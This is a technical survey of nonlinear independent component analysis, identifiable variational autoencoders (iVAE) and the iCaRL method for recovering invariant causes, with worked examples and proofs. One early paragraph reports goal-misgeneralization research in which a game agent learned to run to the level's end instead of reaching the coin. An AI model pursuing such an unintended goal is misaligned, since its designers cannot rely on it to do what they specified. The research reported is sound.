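# Recovering invariant causes with nonlinear independent component analysis: exponential-family latent variable models and their assumptions

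## Spurious features, invariant causes and why hidden variables are hard to recover

Independent component analysis is a group of statistical methods for recovering hidden variables from data in which they are mixed together. The nonlinear version lets the mixing follow an unknown curved function instead of a weighted sum. Machine learning researchers have turned to it because trained models often predict from features that merely accompany the right answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it mislabels a cow on a sandy beach.

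Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with pasture behind 80 per cent of the cows in one and 90 per cent in the other. The link between cows and green backgrounds is strong in both countries but differs in strength, while the link between cows and the shape of a cow is the same in both. That difference is evidence that shape is the more reliable feature. Shuffling the two collections together, which is common practice, removes this evidence.

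The same problem concerns AI safety researchers, because a system can learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it later. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The reward for reaching the coin was correct, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a correct specification does not rule out an undesired goal.

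An environment e is a setting or data source with its own distribution of inputs and targets, like each of the two countries. An invariant cause is a hidden variable that directly causes the target Y, where the distribution of Y given all its causes is the same in every environment. A spurious feature predicts Y in training, but its relation to Y changes across environments. The aim is to find a predictor h that minimizes the largest Rᵉ(h) over all environments, where Rᵉ(h) is the average loss of h in environment e. These include environments that nobody has observed, so the training data cannot determine which predictor is best without some assumption about what stays fixed.

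### A model with one cause and one effect

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend a small example from Arjovsky and colleagues that shows the whole difficulty in three lines:

X₁ = N₁

Y = X₁ + N₂

X₂ = Y + N₃

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances σ₁²(e), σ₂²(e) and σ₃²(e), which depend on the environment e. The task is to predict Y by least squares. (Lu and colleagues print σ in the regression formulas where it should be the variance σ².)

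With a single input, the least-squares coefficient is the input's covariance with Y divided by the input's variance. For X₁, this is σ₁²/σ₁² = 1. For X₂, the covariance is σ₁² + σ₂² and the variance is σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃², so the coefficient depends on all three noise levels.

Regressing on both inputs can predict Y better than regressing on X₁ alone, because the difference X₂ − X₁ equals N₂ + N₃ and so contains information about N₂, the part of Y that X₁ doesn't explain. The best linear estimate of N₂ from this difference is w(X₂ − X₁), with w = σ₂²/(σ₂² + σ₃²). The prediction is therefore (1 − w)X₁ + wX₂, where w also varies with the environment.

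The table gives the coefficients in three environments. A and B are the training environments that Arjovsky and colleagues use, with σ₁² = σ₂² = 10 in A, σ₁² = σ₂² = 20 in B, and σ₃² = 1 in both. C is a new environment with σ₁² = σ₂² = 10 and σ₃² = 100.

| Inputs to the regression | Coefficient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | on X₁: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | on X₂: (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
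| X₁ and X₂ | on X₁: σ₃²/(σ₂² + σ₃²) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| X₁ and X₂ | on X₂: σ₂²/(σ₂² + σ₃²) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

Only the regression on X₁ keeps its coefficient across environments, but it has a higher training error. A regression on both inputs, fitted to equal amounts of data from A and B, puts a weight of 15/16 on X₂ and has a mean squared error of about 0.94, against 15 for X₁ alone. An ordinary learner that minimises training error will therefore always choose the regression on both inputs. In environment C, that same fitted regression has an error of about 88, while X₁ alone has an error of 10. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow an environment in which an outside intervention sets X₂ to a million. If such interventions have no upper limit, every linear predictor that puts any weight on X₂ has an unbounded worst-case error.

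X₁ does not strictly meet the definition of an invariant cause across environments A and B, because the noise on Y has a different variance in each. The mean of Y given X₁ is the same in both, but the full distribution is not. Both papers allow this weaker form of invariance, since the noise variance does not change the best prediction under squared error. Environments A and C satisfy the strict definition, because σ₂² is 10 in both, and the weight on X₂ still changes from 0.91 to 0.09.

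### Invariant risk minimization

The training data don't label which input is the cause, so the learner must find the stable regression another way. Invariant risk minimization, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation Φ of the input such that the same classifier w on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment. Among the pairs (Φ, w) that meet this condition, it selects the one with the lowest total training loss. In the example, Φ = X₁ meets the condition with w = 1, but Φ = (X₁, X₂) does not, because its best weights differ between A and B. Checking the condition exactly requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty on the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments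 extends to all environments, but only for linear representations and linear classifiers. They tried to state a nonlinear counterpart of their diversity condition but could not prove that it generally holds, and other researchers later found nonlinear settings in which the method fails.

### Mixing functions and identifiability

The pixels of a photograph are nonlinear functions of the variables of interest. In a more realistic version of the example, Lu and colleagues hide X₁ and X₂ and let the learner observe only a transformation of them. Every coordinate of the observation can then depend on both variables, just as a change in lighting or camera angle alters the pixels of both the cow and the pasture. Searching for a subset of coordinates that contains only the cause therefore won't work.

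In the general form of this set-up, a mixing function f turns n unobserved, or latent, variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) into the observed input x = f(z), possibly with added noise. Neither z nor f is known. Most of the theory assumes that f is injective, meaning that different latent values never give the same noise-free input, so f loses no information. The strategy is to recover z, work out which latent variables cause Y, and predict Y from those alone.

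Whether the first step can succeed depends on identifiability. A model with parameters θ gives the inputs a distribution p_θ(x), and it is identifiable in the strict sense if p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for all x implies θ = θ′. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple case where this fails. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is at least zero and "tails" otherwise. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean and standard deviation of 1 produce the same distribution of flips as a mean and standard deviation of 5. No estimation method can tell the two cases apart from any number of flips.

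The strict definition of identifiability is too demanding for latent variables, since renumbering them or measuring one on another scale changes nothing of substance. A more useful requirement is that any two models that perfectly fit the observed distribution agree on the latent variables up to a stated set of harmless changes. Componentwise identifiability allows reordering and a separate one-variable transformation of each latent variable, such as replacing z₁ by its cube. Block identifiability is weaker, because it guarantees recovery of a group of latent variables but not of its individual members. For prediction, block identifiability of the causes would be enough, because a flexible classifier can work from any invertible recoding of them, as long as the recoding doesn't mix in spurious features such as the pasture.

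A common tool for fitting models of this kind is the variational autoencoder. It combines a prior distribution p(z) over the latent variables with two neural networks, a decoder that gives the distribution p(x|z) of inputs for each latent value, and an encoder q(z|x) that estimates which latent values lie behind a given input. The probability of an input, p(x), is an integral over all values of z and usually too expensive to compute. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

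log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)]

The gap between the two sides measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true posterior p(z|x) under the model, and it is zero when the two are the same. But even perfect training only guarantees that the model's p(x) matches the distribution of the data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that without identifiability, the rest of what the model learns, including its latent variables, is generally meaningless.

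### Why independence is not enough

A natural hope is that assuming independent latent variables would pin them down. The standard variational autoencoder does assume this: its prior is a spherical Gaussian, in which every zᵢ is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Take two such variables and let z₁ stand for the animal's shape and z₂ for the pasture. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, so it looks the same from every direction. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

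z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The new variables are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A second model, whose mixing function f′ first undoes the rotation and then applies f, produces exactly the same input, f′(z′) = f(z), for every photograph. The two models have the same prior and the same distribution of inputs, so no amount of data can distinguish them. In the second model, however, both latent variables are equal blends of shape and pasture, so a classifier that uses z₁′ alone depends on pasture, the spurious feature.

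Rotating independent variables that are not Gaussian generally makes them dependent. When f is linear, independent component analysis uses this to rule out rotated solutions and recover non-Gaussian variables up to order and scale. Khemakhem and colleagues show that this fails when f is nonlinear. Any continuous variable becomes uniform when passed through its own cumulative distribution function, and a uniform variable becomes Gaussian when passed through the inverse of the Gaussian one. So one can turn each zᵢ into a Gaussian, rotate, and turn the results back into variables with the original distributions. These variables are independent, but they are still blends of the zᵢ. An unrestricted f′ can undo all of these steps before applying f, so it produces the same data from the blends.

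Rotations are only one family of wrong answers. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. The construction goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952 and is surprisingly short. Take any two observed variables and define

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

The function g passes X₂ through its conditional distribution function given x₁, so the result is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, and therefore independent of x₁. The pair (x₁, g) is therefore a valid set of independent components, so a single pixel could pass for one of the hidden variables behind a photograph. The same construction works after any initial scrambling of the data, so almost anything can pass for a hidden variable. Very strong restrictions on f can exclude such solutions,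 but they also exclude many functions worth allowing.

### An observed variable that shifts the latent distribution

These constructions have to match only one distribution of the latent variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) removes that freedom by adding an auxiliary variable u, which is observed alongside x and changes the distribution of z. This variable can be a time segment, a class label or the index of the environment. Given u, the latent variables are independent, so log p(z|u) is a sum of terms that each involve only one zᵢ. The mixing function does not depend on u, so a rival solution must use the same f′ to produce independent variables at every value of u.

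The 45-degree rotation fails this test. Let both latent variables have variance 1 in the first environment, and let the variance of z₂ rise to 4 in the second. In the first environment, z₁′ and z₂′ are independent, as before. In the second, their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, a correlation of −0.6, which rules out the second model. Two environments are enough to rule out this rotation, but not every nonlinear alternative. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain the general intuition by counting constraints, since each additional segment of data with its own distribution adds its own set of independence constraints.

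Not every shift between environments helps recover the latent variables. If only the means of z₁ and z₂ had changed, the rotated pair would have stayed independent in both environments, and we could not have ruled out the blends of shape and pasture. Khemakhem and colleagues worked out what kind of shift is needed, and how much, when the latent variables follow an exponential-family distribution given u. This broad class of distributions includes the Gaussian.

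## The identifiability theorem for exponential-family priors

Khemakhem and colleagues built on two earlier methods that recover latent variables by training a classifier. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) cut a time series into segments and trained a neural network to classify each data point by segment. An optimal classifier must estimate how much more probable a data point is in one segment than in another, which depends only on the aspects of the latent variables that change between segments. If the segments differ only in the variances of zero-mean Gaussian latent variables, the network's last hidden layer equals the squares z₁², …, zₙ², up to an invertible linear map. Hyvärinen and Morioka removed that map with linear independent component analysis.

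Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replaced the segment with any auxiliary variable u. They trained a classifier to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u shuffled. This recovers each latent variable separately if the latent distributions are complicated enough and there are 2n + 1 suitable values of u. The proof fails for exponential families with a single sufficient statistic, where a linear map again remains. Applying linear independent component analysis to the pooled data removes the map only if the latent variables are independent after pooling, which independence given u doesn't guarantee. For example, shape and pasture could be independent among cows and among camels, but dependent in the pooled photographs because both differ between the two animals.

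Khemakhem and colleagues showed that the linear map can usually be reduced to a reordering without assuming independence in the pooled data. Their theory also allows for noise and for more input dimensions than latent variables. They replaced the classifier with a variational autoencoder and called the result the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE.

### The model

In the iVAE model, the input has at least n dimensions, and independent noise ε blurs it:

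x = f(z) + ε

The latent variables follow a factorised exponential-family prior:

p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp[Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)]

Each latent variable has k sufficient statistics Tᵢⱼ, which are fixed functions of its value. The natural parameters λᵢⱼ(u) weight these statistics in condition u, where a condition is one observed value of the auxiliary variable. Qᵢ is a fixed baseline, and Zᵢ(u) scales the density so it integrates to one.

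For example, the logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean μ and variance σ² is (μ/σ²)z − z²/(2σ²), plus a term that does not contain z. If both the mean and the variance can change across conditions, then k = 2, the statistics are z and z², and the natural parameters are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). If the mean stays at zero and only the variance changes, then z² is the only statistic needed and k = 1.

A change of condition can alter only λ. The mixing function, the statistics, the baselines and the noise stay the same. A new country may have greener or more varied pasture, but pasture must turn into pixels in the same way everywhere. The product form of the prior also means that, within one condition, the pasture carries no information about the animal's shape. The learner does not know f, T or λ, but the theorem takes n, k and the noise distribution as given, since it compares only models that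 share them.

### The four assumptions

The first theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues rests on four assumptions:

1. The characteristic function of the noise, which is the Fourier transform of its density, is non-zero almost everywhere. This makes it possible to undo the blurring. Gaussian noise qualifies, since its characteristic function is never zero.
2. The mixing function f is injective, so exactly one latent value f⁻¹(x) lies behind each noise-free input. If a cow on grass and a camel on sand could produce identical images, nobody could tell from the image which of the two was there.
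3. The statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and no weighted combination of one latent variable's statistics is constant over a range of values. This excludes redundant statistics. It also excludes a pair that Hyvärinen and Morioka suggested, max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0), because the second is zero for every positive z.
4. There are nk + 1 conditions u₀, …, uₙₖ for which the following nk × nk matrix is invertible:

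L = (λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀))

Here λ(u) lists all nk natural parameters in condition u, so each column of L records how one condition differs from u₀. This fourth assumption, called sufficient variability, is the most demanding. With ten Gaussian latent variables whose means and variances both change, it requires 21 suitably different conditions, but many benchmark datasets have only a few.

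Now suppose that a second model, with mixing function f̃, statistics T̃ and natural parameters λ̃, gives the same distribution of inputs as the true model in every condition. Write z = f⁻¹(x) and z̃ = f̃⁻¹(x) for the latent values that the two models assign to a noise-free input. The theorem states that

T(z) = A·T̃(z̃) + c

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c. However curved f and f̃ are, the two sets of statistics can differ only by a linear map and a shift.

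### The proof

The proof begins by removing the noise. Because ε is independent of f(z), the density of x is the convolution of their two densities. A Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so the equality of the two models becomes

F[p(f(z)|u)] · φ = F[p(f̃(z̃)|u)] · φ

where F is the Fourier transform and φ is the characteristic function of the noise. By the first assumption, φ is non-zero almost everywhere. Dividing both sides by it and transforming back shows that the two models also agree on the distribution of noise-free inputs. This does not clean up any single photograph. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti point out, even someone who knows the mixing function exactly cannot recover the latent values behind a noisy observation without some error.

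From here on, let x be a noise-free input. Its density is the density of the latent value z = f⁻¹(x), multiplied by a factor J(x) that accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space at that point. This factor comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x|u) = log J(x) + Σᵢ log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − Σᵢ log Zᵢ(u) + T(z)·λ(u)

The first two terms depend only on x, the third depends only on the condition, and the last depends on both.

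The next step is to choose u₀ as a reference, or pivot, and subtract its equation from that of every other condition:

log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = T(z)·[λ(u) − λ(u₀)] + b(u)

where b(u) collects the terms that do not depend on x. The Jacobian and the baselines have cancelled. With only one condition there would be nothing to subtract, and a freely chosen mixing function could use its Jacobian term to compensate for almost any change in the latent variables. That is how the counterexamples with a single latent distribution work.

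The left-hand side depends only on the distribution of the noise-free inputs, so it is the same for both models. Their right-hand sides must therefore be equal as well. This gives one equation for each of the conditions u₁, …, uₙₖ, and together they read

Lᵀ·T(z) = L̃ᵀ·T̃(z̃) + b

where L̃ is the second model's version of L, Lᵀ is the transpose of L, and b is a constant vector. Since L is invertible, we can multiply both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ. The result is T(z) = A·T̃(z̃) + c, with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ and c = (Lᵀ)⁻¹b.

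We still have to show that A is invertible, because we did not assume that L̃ is. If A were not invertible, some weighted combination of its rows would be zero. The same combination of the true statistics T(z) would then be constant for all z. Since the latent variables can vary separately, this would make some combination of a single latent variable's statistics constant, which the third assumption rules out.

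None of these steps requires the latent variables to be independent. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, showed that the linear relation follows from the exponential-family form of the prior alone. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, similarly showed that for Gaussian mixtures passed through piecewise linear functions, the latent variables are identifiable up to a linear map and a shift without assuming independence. Adding that assumption narrows the map to reordering and rescaling.

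### An example with two Gaussian latent variables

Suppose shape z₁ and pasture z₂ are Gaussian with mean zero, and only their variances change between environments. A zero-mean Gaussian density with precision τ (1 divided by the variance) is proportional to exp(−τz²/2), so the statistic is T = z² and the natural parameter is λ = −τ/2. With n = 2 and k = 1, the theorem requires three environments. The table compares two possible sets.

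| Set | Environment | Precisions of (z₁, z₂) | λ(u) | λ(u) − λ(u₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | u₀ | (1, 1) | (−1/2, −1/2) | |
| First | u₁ | (2, 1) | (−1, −1/2) | (−1/2, 0) |
| First | u₂ | (1, 3) | (−1/2, −3/2) | (0, −1) |
| Second | u₀ | (1, 1) | (−1/2, −1/2) | |
| Second | u₁ | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | (−1/2, −1/2) |
| Second | u₂ | (3, 3) | (−3/2, −3/2) | (−1, −1) |

The last column of the table supplies the columns of L. In the first set, the determinant of L is (−1/2)(−1) − 0 = 1/2, so L is invertible. The subtraction step gives

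log p(x|u₁) − log p(x|u₀) = −z₁²/2 + (log 2)/2

log p(x|u₂) − log p(x|u₀) = −z₂² + (log 3)/2

With unlimited data, a learner could compute both left-hand sides for every input x without knowing anything about f. One of these comparisons depends only on shape and the other only on pasture. Any model that fits the data must reproduce both.

The 45-degree rotation therefore fails here. Its blends of shape and pasture have a covariance of −1/4 in u₁ and 1/3 in u₂, but the factorised prior requires both to be zero.

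In the second set, the determinant is (−1/2)(−1) − (−1)(−1/2) = 0, so L has no inverse. The subtraction step now gives

log p(x|u₁) − log p(x|u₀) = −(z₁² + z₂²)/2 + log 2

log p(x|u₂) − log p(x|u₀) = −(z₁² + z₂²) + log 3

Both comparisons depend only on z₁² + z₂², which a rotation leaves unchanged. The rotated variables are independent Gaussians with the same precisions as the originals in all three environments. A model whose latent variables are equal blends of shape and pasture therefore fits all the data perfectly. More environments with equal precisions, such as (4, 4) or (5, 5), would not help, because the two precisions have to change in different proportions.

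L also fails to be invertible if one latent variable has the same distribution in every condition, because its row is then all zeros. The theorem therefore requires the distributions of even the invariant causes to change across conditions. This is consistent with the definition of invariant causes, which requires only that Y depend on them in the same way in every condition.

Wu interprets sufficient variability as breaking symmetries. The rotation in the second set is a symmetry because it leaves the latent distribution unchanged in every environment. When the means and variances of Gaussian latent variables both change, and the learner knows which condition each data point comes from, the only possible linear symmetries are sign flips, provided L is invertible. The changes in the means rule those out too.

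### How the linear map becomes a reordering

The relation T(z) = A·T̃(z̃) + c is too weak for finding invariant causes because it allows each true statistic to be a weighted sum of all the second model's statistics. Every recovered variable might then depend on both shape and pasture. Khemakhem and colleagues proved two further theorems that exclude this mixing, one for k ≥ 2 and one for k = 1. Both use the factorised prior, in which each statistic depends on a single latent variable.

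The theorem for k ≥ 2 also assumes that the statistics are twice differentiable and that f has second-order cross-derivatives. Gaussians whose means and variances both change show the idea. Solving the linear relation for the second model's statistics expresses each of them as a sum of terms that involve only one true latent variable. If we differentiate such a sum first with respect to z₁ and then with respect to z₂, every term vanishes. The second model's first latent variable has two statistics, z̃₁ and z̃₁², so this gives two equations:

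∂²z̃₁/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0

2(∂z̃₁/∂z₁)(∂z̃₁/∂z₂) + 2z̃₁·∂²z̃₁/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0

Substituting the first equation into the second leaves (∂z̃₁/∂z₁)(∂z̃₁/∂z₂) = 0. At any given point, z̃₁ can therefore depend on shape or on pasture, but not on both. It also cannot switch between them from one region to another, because the Jacobian between the two sets of latent variables would be singular where the switch happened. So each recovered variable corresponds to one true latent variable throughout, which is componentwise identifiability.

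With k = 1 there is only one such equation, and it does not exclude blends. The second theorem instead assumes that the statistic is not monotonic, meaning that it rises over some values and falls over others, and that the partial derivatives of f are continuous. Zero-mean Gaussians with changing variances meet the first requirement, because z² falls until zero and then rises. By the linear relation, the second model's first variable satisfies

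z̃₁² = a·z₁² + b·z₂² + d

for some constants a, b and d. The left-hand side is never negative and does reach zero. If a or b were negative, the right-hand side would be negative for some latent values, so neither can be. If both were positive, the right-hand side would reach its minimum only at z₁ = z₂ = 0, and z̃₁ would be zero at that single point. But z̃₁ = 0 can occur together with any value of z̃₂, which makes a whole line of different latent values. Because both mixing functions are injective, different latent values in one model correspond to different latent values in the other, so a line cannot correspond to a point. One of the coefficients a and b must therefore be zero, and z̃₁ depends on shape alone or on pasture alone.

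The remaining ambiguity is a separate transformation of each variable, whose form depends on the sufficient statistics. For Gaussians with changing means and variances, the relation makes each true latent variable at most a quadratic function of its recovered version. A quadratic function on the whole real line is one-to-one only if its squared term is zero, so each variable is recovered up to scale and shift. When only the variance changes, the relation by itself determines only the variable's square. Hyvärinen and Morioka showed that, if the mixing is smooth and invertible, the variable's sign can also be recovered, up to a single flip applied to all its values.

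The theorems also don't determine the order of the variables. Even a learner who recovers shape and pasture perfectly doesn't know which is which, or which of them causes Y.

### When only the means shift

The theorem for k = 1 excludes monotonic statistics, so it does not cover Gaussian latent variables whose variances are fixed at 1 and only their means change. For these variables, the term −z²/2 is the same in every condition and belongs to the baseline Q. The only remaining statistic is T = z, which is monotonic, and its natural parameter is the mean.

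If the means of shape and pasture in three environments are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix L is the identity matrix, so sufficient variability holds and the first theorem applies. After the 45-degree rotation, the variables are still independent Gaussians with variance 1 in every environment, and only their means change, to (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The rotated model has different natural parameters from the true one, but it satisfies every assumption and fits the data perfectly. Khemakhem and colleagues prove in a separate proposition that A cannot be reduced to a permutation in this case. Adding environments does not help, no matter how many there are or how much their means differ.

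The first theorem still guarantees here that the variables recovered by any solution that fits are linear mixtures of the true latent variables, whereas previously the mixtures could be arbitrarily nonlinear. But a linear mixture can still include pasture in every recovered variable.

The exception depends on the Gaussian shape. If the latent variables had a non-Gaussian baseline and T = z, the first theorem would again leave a linear map, but linear independent component analysis within a single environment could resolve that map. For Gaussians, the remedy is to let the variances change along with the means, which raises k to 2 and the number of conditions the theorem requires from n + 1 to 2n + 1.

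### Training and the consistency claim

The theorems describe what follows if a model fits the data perfectly. To find such a model, iVAE maximises a version of the variational autoencoder's lower bound that includes u:

log p(x|u) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z) + log p(z|u) − log q(z|x, u)]

The encoder q(z|x, u) now receives the condition as well as the input. The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the input from the encoder's latent values. Together, the other two penalise the encoder when its distribution differs from the prior. iVAE learns λ(u) along with the encoder and decoder, so each condition has its own prior instead of sharing a fixed one.

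Khemakhem and colleagues proved that this procedure is consistent: it converges to the true parameters, up to the linear relation of the first theorem. The result requires infinite data, an exact maximum of the bound over all parameters, and a family of encoders flexible enough to contain the true posterior p(z|x, u). An encoder that can match the model's posterior closes the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood, so maximising the bound also maximises the likelihood. With infinite data, maximum likelihood makes the model's p(x|u) equal to the true one in every condition. The identifiability theorem then implies that the learned parameters match the true ones up to that linear relation.

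Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, add that the generative model must be able to approximate any function. No real training run meets all of these requirements. For instance, the encoder typically outputs a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each latent variable, but the true posterior is generally not Gaussian when the mixing function is nonlinear. The global maximum is also difficult to find because the bound is not convex in the networks' weights.

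One known failure of optimisation is posterior collapse, in which the encoder's output converges to the prior and the recovered variables lose the information in the input. *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE* (Kim et al., 2022) aims to prevent this. In an iVAE, a completely collapsed encoder would give the same latent distribution for every photograph from the same condition, whether the cow was large or small. The bound contributes to the problem because it rewards closeness to the prior, which can trap training in a poor local optimum. The consistency result assumes the global optimum, so it does not apply to such a run. Simulations with known latent variables are the main way to find out how close ordinary training gets to that optimum.

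### The corrigendum on discrete data

The 2020 conference version of the paper by Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that the theory also covers discrete observations, such as pixels that are either black or white. They withdrew this claim in a corrigendum attached to an updated version in December 2020. The abstract in the conference proceedings still includes discrete observations, so a reader who finds only that version could easily miss the correction.

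Discrete data break injectivity. Suppose a camera records only whether each pixel's underlying brightness is above some threshold. Many different values of f(z) + ε then produce the same picture, so the mapping has no inverse. The noise-removal step also fails, because it needs the full density of a continuous variable, whereas d black-or-white pixels determine only 2ᵈ − 1 separate probabilities in each condition. The computer-simulated coin described earlier is the case d = 1.

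With this correction, the theorem does not guarantee recovery from discrete data, though recovery may still be possible. *Binary Independent Component Analysis* (2021) also notes the error in the original proof and describes independent component analysis of binary data as still challenging. The correction is most relevant to data such as text, yes-or-no survey answers and small counts. Digital photographs are also discrete, but researchers usually treat them as continuous because each colour channel has 256 brightness levels.

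*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle et al., 2021) extended the first theorem to statistics that are not differentiable. A latent variable can then be discrete, such as whether the photograph contains a fence, as long as the observations are continuous.

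## From recovered variables to invariant causes: iCaRL and related models

Even a perfectly trained iVAE does not determine which latent variables cause Y. *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lu et al., 2022) addresses this with a method called iCaRL, which recovers the latent variables, tests which of them cause Y, and trains a predictor on those alone.

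### The causal graph

Lu and colleagues place four conditions on the causal graph:

1. Every latent variable depends on Y, on the environment e, or on both. A variable that depends on neither is of no use for prediction and counts as noise.
2. The graph has no causal loops.
3. Once the latent variables are given, the input x depends on neither Y nor e. With shape, pasture and light fixed, a change of label or country does not change the picture.
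4. Once its direct causes are given, Y does not depend on e.

Otherwise, the latent variables may influence one another in any way, and these influences may change or vanish between environments. A latent variable that does not cause Y can be an effect of Y, like X₂ in the three-line example, or share a cause with Y. That shared cause must be another latent variable or the environment, because the method excludes hidden common causes outside the model.

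### Phase one: recovering the latent variables

iCaRL uses the label–environment pair as the auxiliary variable. Its prior is

p(z|y, e) = [Q(z)/Z(y, e)] · exp(T(z)·λ(y, e))

This prior does not have to factorise, because two causes of Y generally become dependent once Y is given. T therefore has two parts. One contains at least two statistics for each latent variable, such as zᵢ and zᵢ². The other is the output of a neural network that takes all the latent variables as input and can represent dependence between them. Lu and colleagues call the model NF-iVAE, where "NF" stands for "non-factorised".

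The model can condition the causes of Y on Y itself because p(z|y, e) is a well-defined distribution whichever way the causation runs. It can therefore describe both causes and effects of Y.

Let K be the total number of statistics in T, including the network's outputs. Theorem 1 keeps iVAE's assumptions about the noise and the injective mixing function. It also requires f to have second-order cross-derivatives, the single-variable statistics to be twice differentiable, and K + 1 label–environment pairs for which the K × K matrix of differences between natural parameters is invertible. Under these assumptions, the latent variables are componentwise identifiable. If Y alone takes enough suitable values, one environment is sufficient.

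The proof follows iVAE's. The linear relation between the two models' statistics still holds because it doesn't require a factorised prior. To reduce this linear map to a reordering, iVAE's proof uses the fact that the statistics' cross-derivatives are zero. Lu and colleagues preserve this property by using a ReLU network. Because the network is piecewise linear, its cross-derivatives are zero except at the boundaries between linear pieces, where they do not exist.

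Training is harder than in iVAE, because Z(y, e) is now an integral over all the latent variables jointly. Lu and colleagues avoid computing it by using score matching, which compares the gradients of log-densities instead of the densities themselves. Since Z(y, e) does not depend on z, it disappears from the gradient. The encoder and decoder maximise the usual lower bound while the prior stays fixed. The prior is fitted by minimising

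E‖∇ log q(z|x, y, e) − ∇ log p(z|y, e)‖²

while the encoder stays fixed. Both gradients are with respect to z.

Theorem 2 states that this procedure is consistent, but the proof in the 2021 version contains a mistake. According to the proof, the score-matching term falls to zero, which would make the two gradients equal. But q depends on the individual input and p does not, so equality would mean posterior collapse.

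With unlimited data and a flexible enough prior, score matching instead fits the prior to the average of the encoder's distributions over all inputs in each label–environment pair. For a given encoder, this prior also maximises the lower bound. The true model is therefore still a solution of the combined procedure, but the proof does not show that training will find it.

### Phase two: finding the causes

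Suppose A and B are independent causes of Y, with Y = A + B + N, where A, B and N are Gaussian with variance 1. Someone who knows that Y is high and A is low can infer that B is probably high. Given Y, the correlation between A and B is −0.5. By contrast, a cause and an effect of Y, or two effects of Y, are usually dependent but become independent given Y.

Lu and colleagues turn this into a rule that the dependence between two latent variables increases after conditioning on Y only if both are causes of Y. iCaRL runs an independence test and a conditional independence test on every pair, compares the p-values, and looks for a set of variables in which every pair shows this increase. When the signal between two causes is weak, iCaRL can still keep a variable that is conditionally dependent on more than half of the other causes.

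The rule tests pairs of variables, so it cannot find the cause when Y has only one. Lu and colleagues consider this case highly unlikely in practice and treat it in an appendix. If no pair passes, iCaRL uses an existing algorithm that maps the part of the causal graph around Y.

iCaRL also has a faster procedure for latent variables that are independent of one another given Y and e. It examines each variable separately. Ten graphs are possible for the variable, Y and e, and in four of them the variable causes Y. Conditional independence tests identify six of the ten graphs. The other four form two pairs, and the graphs in each pair differ only in whether the variable causes Y or Y causes the variable. Telling the graphs in a pair apart requires further methods and assumptions, such as that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism producing its effect change independently across environments.

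### Phase three: predicting in a new environment

iCaRL then trains a predictor on the selected variables by minimising the ordinary loss summed over the training environments. It no longer needs the nested optimisation of invariant risk minimization, since it learns the representation and the predictor separately.

A new environment creates a practical problem. The encoder q(z|x, y, e) takes the label and the environment as inputs, but the label of a new photograph is unknown and the encoder has never seen the new environment. iCaRL uses the decoder instead, because the third graph condition makes p(x|z) the same everywhere. It searches for the latent values that best explain the input by maximising

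log p(x|z) − λ₁‖z_causes‖² − λ₂‖z_others‖²

The search starts from latent values sampled from the training data, and the last two terms keep the solution on a reasonable scale. Lu and colleagues take this step from *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020). (Both papers print the penalties with plus signs, which would reward large values instead of limiting them.)

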